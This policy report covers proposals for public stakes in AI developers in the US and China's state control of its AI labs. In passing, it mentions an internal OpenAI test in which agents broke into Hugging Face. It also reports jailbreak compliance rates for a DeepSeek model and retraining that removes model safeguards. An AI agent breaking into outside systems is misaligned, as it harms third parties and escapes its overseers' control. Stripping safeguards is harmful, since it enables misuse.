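OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on April 6, 2026, in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people who own no shares. It could invest in firms that use AI as well as those that build it, according to passages quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The paper calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and leaves governments and companies to work out where the first money would come from.

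Altman first pitched a government stake to Trump privately in early 2025, according to NOTUS reporting cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Under the plan they discussed, AI companies would voluntarily hand over shares, and the returns would fund public purposes such as payments to households. In July 2026, the reported figure was 5 percent of OpenAI (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1 to 5 percent and reported that OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

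Trump liked the idea partly because he expected it to make AI more popular. He told reporters in June that Americans would share in AI's success and "by doing that, they're going to like it better". According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a government).

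No AI developer had announced such a deal by early December. In the fall, TIME asked Trump whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not held talks about such a deal. By late November Trump had turned to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models. He told CNBC he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. White House officials told Semafor that he was serious about the idea, though he had not yet raised it with the company.

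### Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would impose a one-time tax on any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. The tax would be paid in enough newly issued shares to give the government 50 percent of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

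The tax would cover model developers as well as makers of AI chips, data centers and advanced robots. Companies like Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest of the company, which looks unrealistic for a company that uses AI in most of its products.

A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and send representatives to each company's board. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by House and Senate leaders, and no more than four members could belong to the same party. The representatives could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of profit.

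With exactly half the votes, the commission could not win a vote alone, and neither could the other shareholders. But the other shareholders would rarely all agree, and the commission would need only a few of them to get its way, so the plan would give the state more control than a requirement for joint consent would. Shareholders do not normally vote on training runs or product launches, however, so the commission would have to work through its directors. They could stop a launch only if they heard about it in time and enough of the board agreed.

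| | Intel | U.S. Steel | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9.9% | One golden share | 1–5% | 50% |
| Cost to the government | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded | None | None | None |
| Say in decisions | No board seat | Veto over some decisions | No terms agreed | Half the votes, plus directors |
| Money | Gains or losses on the shares | Little or none | Returns for public purposes | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year |

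Payments to the public might be slow to arrive. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Since the other shareholders would receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year to fund the public's $350 billion payout. Many of them make no profit, and Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

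OpenAI's offer would bring in far less. A 5 percent stake at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company sought in the fall would be worth $70 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $10.

Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, and TAG24 gave it virtually no chance when he introduced it. The bill will expire when this Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce it in January. The new Democratic majorities may be more sympathetic, but Trump could veto it. He is interested in government ownership of shares but not, as far as anyone knows, in a commission with half the votes.

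### What a delay would cost an owner

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it slows that company down. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government has invested in.

The size of the problem depends on the size of the stake. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion, and that a safety delay would cut that by a tenth but make an accident costing the public $1 trillion less likely. An official who weighed only the government's loss on its stake against the harm to the public would order the delay if it reduced the chance of the accident by at least the amount in the last row.

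| | No shares | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $0 | $70 billion | $700 billion |
| Government's loss from the delay | $0 | $7 billion | $70 billion |
| Reduction in risk that justifies the delay | Any | 0.7 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

If the government held a 5 percent stake, the official would still act on fairly small risks, but at 50 percent they would let the company continue even if waiting would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by 5 percentage points.

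One reply is that an official with no shares is too quick to order a delay, because the $140 billion is a real loss that the official does not bear. A small stake might make the government take some of that loss into account. The government already has a financial interest, since federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of profits. For a profitable company, a 5 percent stake would raise the government's share of profits by about a fifth, and a 50 percent stake would nearly triple it.

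Taxes do less to bias a regulator, though, because every profitable company pays them. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, the Treasury can collect the tax from Anthropic instead. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would want OpenAI to win. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a personal stake in one of the teams. The problem would be smaller if every leading developer contributed shares, as Altman suggests, or if the government held its shares through a fund that invested across the whole economy.

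A government that owned shares in every developer could slow the race among American companies. A fund that held half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little when one took customers from the other, so it would lose little by telling both to wait. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. That clause is meant to prevent a cartel, but it would probably also rule out a joint pause, the kind of coordination that Amodei wants the government to make possible.

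Household payments would add political pressure against delaying AI products. Because the bill sets the payout at 5 percent of the fund's value, a delay that cut AI share prices by a tenth would turn a $1,000 check into $900. Alaska, whose oil fund is one of Sanders's models, shows how strongly voters can defend such a check. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the annual dividend roughly in half, and the candidate who won the governorship in 2018 had promised to restore it and repay what residents had lost. A regulator who delayed a popular AI product might face similar anger, especially if the public couldn't see that the delay had prevented an accident.

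### A veto without the income

A golden share could let an agency block a training run or a release without receiving any of the company's profits, so the agency would lose no money from a delay. Sanders's bill would partly separate control from financial interest. Commissioners would have to sell any AI shares, could not join an AI company for five years after leaving, and could be removed only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. But the same commission would manage the fund, with financial solvency among its goals, and would draw its budget from it. Giving the votes to one body and the money to another would separate the two more fully.

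Even then, the agency would answer to politicians who want economic growth and, if a wealth fund existed, large payments to voters. The Atomic Energy Commission had no shares to protect, but its duty to promote nuclear power still made it lenient. A veto without income removes one reason to be lenient, but the agency also needs a narrow job and members a president cannot easily replace.

A government could also use a golden share to veto too much. An owner who would lose money from a veto has some reason to use it sparingly, but the holder of a golden share can use it for unrelated purposes, as happened with the Illinois steel plant. Limiting the veto to listed safety decisions and requiring the government to publish its reasons would make this harder.

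A golden share carries less risk of concentrating power than a large voting stake, because it lets the government block a company's actions but not force it to act. If the government had controlled half of Anthropic's votes in February 2026, it might have replaced the directors who supported Amodei's limits on military use, which a golden share would not have let it do. Under Sanders's bill, an independent commission would hold the votes, so the Pentagon could not have replaced the directors alone, but it might have tried to persuade the commission.

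Neither kind of share helps much against misuse unless it comes with a right to information. The government could own a tenth of OpenAI on the same terms as its Intel stake and learn nothing about an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### The public's claim, and its critics

One of Sanders's two arguments for public shares, which Baig and Annett also make, is that the public helped to create the models and so should share in the wealth. Thierer would rely on broad taxes or general regulation instead. But a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that loses money, even if its owners grow rich as its value rises. Public shares would capture that rise early.

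Sanders's second argument is that the public should have the power to "say no" to harmful developments. He thinks this goes further than Altman's proposal. He cites Norway's fund as a precedent, but it is a better model for sharing money than for exercising power, because it holds no more than 10 percent of any company.

The two plans face different legal objections. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the law professor Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock without compensation violates the Fifth Amendment, even if Congress calls it a tax. Courts rarely treat taxes as seizures, but they have not ruled on one like this. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that a "voluntary" gift under Trump's approach is hard to refuse when the government also controls contracts, antitrust cases and permits.

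A company could also offer shares to win the government's favor. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* describes Altman's offer as a way to ward off a backlash and please the administration, and calls the incentives perverse. It also argues that 5 percent is far too little if AI does as much damage as its makers predict. Lichtenberg raises the possibility that the public would end up rescuing loss-making companies, which he calls "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could still use other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if every household owned a share.

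David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that a government could use AI to censor and monitor citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. This is a serious argument against giving officials control over what models do, but it applies much less to a passive 5 percent stake. The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic also showed that a government can put heavy pressure on a developer without owning any of it.

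Thierer's historical example supports the same conclusion. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares, owned no airline shares. Yet it protected the established airlines so persistently that the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that the government should abolish it. Owning shares would add a motive for favoritism, but refusing to own them would not prevent it.

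Much of the dispute in Washington is about who authorized the existing deals. DeHaven objects that the administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies without approval from Congress, whereas Congress authorized the bank rescues of 2008. Democrats in both chambers have asked for documents on several of the investments. They want safeguards to keep the stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions, and they want to know what would happen to public money if the companies failed.

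A federal stake in Nvidia would be especially awkward. The government decides which Nvidia chips may go to China, so the Treasury would have a financial interest in sales that national security officials may want to block. Trump also owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

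## China: private laboratories steered by the state

China's leading laboratories are mostly private companies, in a hybrid arrangement where the state has much more power than they do. In June 2026 a Chinese state fund invested about $150 million in DeepSeek for a stake of roughly 0.3 percent, valuing the company at just over $50 billion. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a larger stake. But the Chinese government also decides whether some of DeepSeek's staff may travel abroad, and it can order the company's chatbot offline.

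### Who owns the laboratories

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 percent of the company before the June fundraising and supplied about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion raised, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state fund, reportedly the only exception, invested directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, though Reuters could not verify this. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round, so Liang seems to have had some room to bargain. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*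 lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. It is also an investor in Moonshot, the startup that makes Kimi. In 2025, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, took money from investment companies owned by several Chinese cities, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The state sometimes buys a tiny stake in a company to gain influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is a large AI developer, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The arrangement is closer to Washington's golden share in U.S. Steel than to its passive holding in Intel.

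### Registration and security reviews

Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks to test for, and the first group is political content, such as calls to overthrow the government. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered, so the process evidently allows many services to operate. The regulator can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

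The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Washington's voluntary reviews would not have covered such a test either.

Chinese officials also made Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of its founders from leaving China during the investigation. In September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), the CAC was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. American agencies complained the same month that Chinese companies were distilling American models. If both suspicions are right, the two governments object to similar traffic, Beijing because it fears losing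 data and Washington because it fears losing capabilities.

### Chips and state customers

Beijing also influences which chips the laboratories use. Trump said in the spring of 2026 that the Chinese government had broadly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted China to develop its own, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both men have an interest in presenting American export policy as a success, but Chinese chipmakers do now hold 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market, according to an IDC estimate in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

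The state is also a large customer and a supplier of computing power. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and government. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, and a national system to monitor and dispatch it. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity. A laboratory that wants this capacity, or wants state companies as customers, has good reason to follow official priorities even when no rule requires it.

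### Limits on travel

The travel limits have tightened since March 2025, when officials reportedly advised AI executives to avoid the United States. By May 2026, important staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

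In September some executives learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a report relayed by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. 黃 notes that the limits are not a complete ban and may not apply to every family. New State Council rules that took effect on September 15 let officials stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that could endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

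Together these instruments divide the five control rights as follows:

| Right | Who holds it in China |
|---|---|
| Train | The company, though the state influences its chips, money and staff |
| Inspect | The regulator, for services offered to the Chinese public |
| Release | The company and the regulator together for a public service; in practice the company for published weights |
| Set uses | The state sets limits on content and security; the company sets the rest |
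| Stop | Either, except for weights already published |

### Why Beijing has not taken them over

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has little need to own the laboratories because it can influence them in so many other ways, and it would have much to lose by trying. Frontier laboratories depend on elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. Beijing has therefore promised, in policy documents, better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that support.

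The Cairo Review predicts harder measures only in unusual conditions, such as an indispensable laboratory that resisted guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, or evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, it predicts that officials would start with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions.

This argument relies on official language as evidence of motives, and the travel limits count against it. A government whose main concern was keeping talented people happy would not make their children ask permission to go on vacation. Beijing seems willing to risk some of the freedom that is supposed to explain its restraint. Bloomberg warned that the policy may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told ACS that China had done well at bringing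 talent home, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". No published figures show whether recruitment has suffered.

In the best-documented case of a laboratory being redirected, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. After repeated technical failures, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the model, and missed its planned May release. Slow data labeling also contributed to the delay. The next major version, V4, came out in April 2026 and runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*. Official pressure probably delayed DeepSeek in 2025, but it may also have made the company less vulnerable to American export controls.

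### The gap to American models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months at most is consistent with that, though he has a stake in the answer because he argues for pacing that preserves the American lead.

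State steering cannot fully explain the gap. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy. Funding matters too. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, while Anthropic and its shareholders sold $93.5 billion of shares in a single offering. Chinese laboratories might be further behind if they could not learn from American models through distillation. Europe's private laboratories face much less state direction but are generally further behind than China's. No Chinese frontier laboratory operates without state steering, so nobody can measure how well one would do without it.

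### Whether steering slows the race

The Chinese government could order every laboratory in the country to stop a type of training, and none could safely ignore the order. The US government lacks this power, though Amodei's proposed legal limit on self-improving AI would give it a milder version.

There is no public sign that Beijing has slowed the laboratories to prevent a catastrophe. Its binding rules concentrate on content, data and leaks of technology. A framework that a government standards committee published in September 2025 discusses AI that escapes human control or helps people make biological weapons, but it is not binding. The registration process may delay a product launch, yet the main aims of state policy are to spread AI quickly and end China's dependence on foreign chips. State steering probably speeds up the race between China and the United States more than it slows it.

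### Published weights and misuse

DeepSeek published V4's weights, as Chinese laboratories commonly do, and Liang has told investors that he will keep releasing open models. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can see what people do with their own copies of V4.

Users can also remove a model's restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Others can use the same method to remove safeguards against crime, though sometimes the safeguards are so weak that retraining is hardly necessary. CAISI found in September 2025 that, with a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and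 newer models may behave differently, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, though he gave no examples. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind and keep publishing their weights, limiting an American hacking model to trusted partners gives defenders about that long to repair their systems. Open weights also help defenders, especially foreign ones who worry about losing access to American models, as happened with Fable 5. Chinese policy looks odd from a security standpoint, because officials restrict engineers' travel but let the finished models leave the country freely.

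### When a company cannot safely refuse

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. Companies have little prospect of challenging such demands in court. Alibaba's history shows what can happen to a company that defies the state. In October 2020 its co-founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech. Days later, officials stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest initial public offering up to that time. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in an antitrust case.

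Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon and sue, but a Chinese laboratory's public answer on a serious matter would almost always match the government's. Formally sharing release decisions therefore does little to prevent power concentration.

Some weaker checks remain. The government needs engineers' ideas, and it cannot force good ones from engineers who work without enthusiasm. Published weights let people abroad examine the models for censorship, but they don't reveal how officials use AI inside China, for example to monitor citizens. The travel limits make it harder for anyone who objects to leave and speak freely.

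### How each country reads the other

The Cairo Review's main warning is that the US and Chinese governments will each mistake the other's growing influence over AI laboratories for preparation for war. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let private principles obstruct national security. American analysts often assume that Chinese laboratories are already effectively nationalized. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying its research helped modernize China's military.

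Both readings have some basis. But The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies openly use American models. Beijing may therefore have more reason for alarm for now, although Chinese military work would be harder for outsiders to discover. If such fears make the two governments more hostile, that hostility could cancel the benefit of a longer lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

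The Cairo Review supports an idea from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for an international body that would include China and resemble the one that inspects nuclear sites. Trump told the November APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

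### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have made more progress together than that speech suggests. They held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

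Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the new agreement covered "any military decisions" and then that it covered only major operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives neither version, only Xi's call for AI to remain under human control.

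Trump also said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, and it depends on rules inside each country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

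Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours. It is unclear whether a laboratory would have to report an attack by its own agent on someone else. The United States has no general federal incident-reporting requirement for AI developers. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could not have warned Beijing during that time, because they would not have known that OpenAI's agents were involved.

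The dialogue has not slowed the competition over chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
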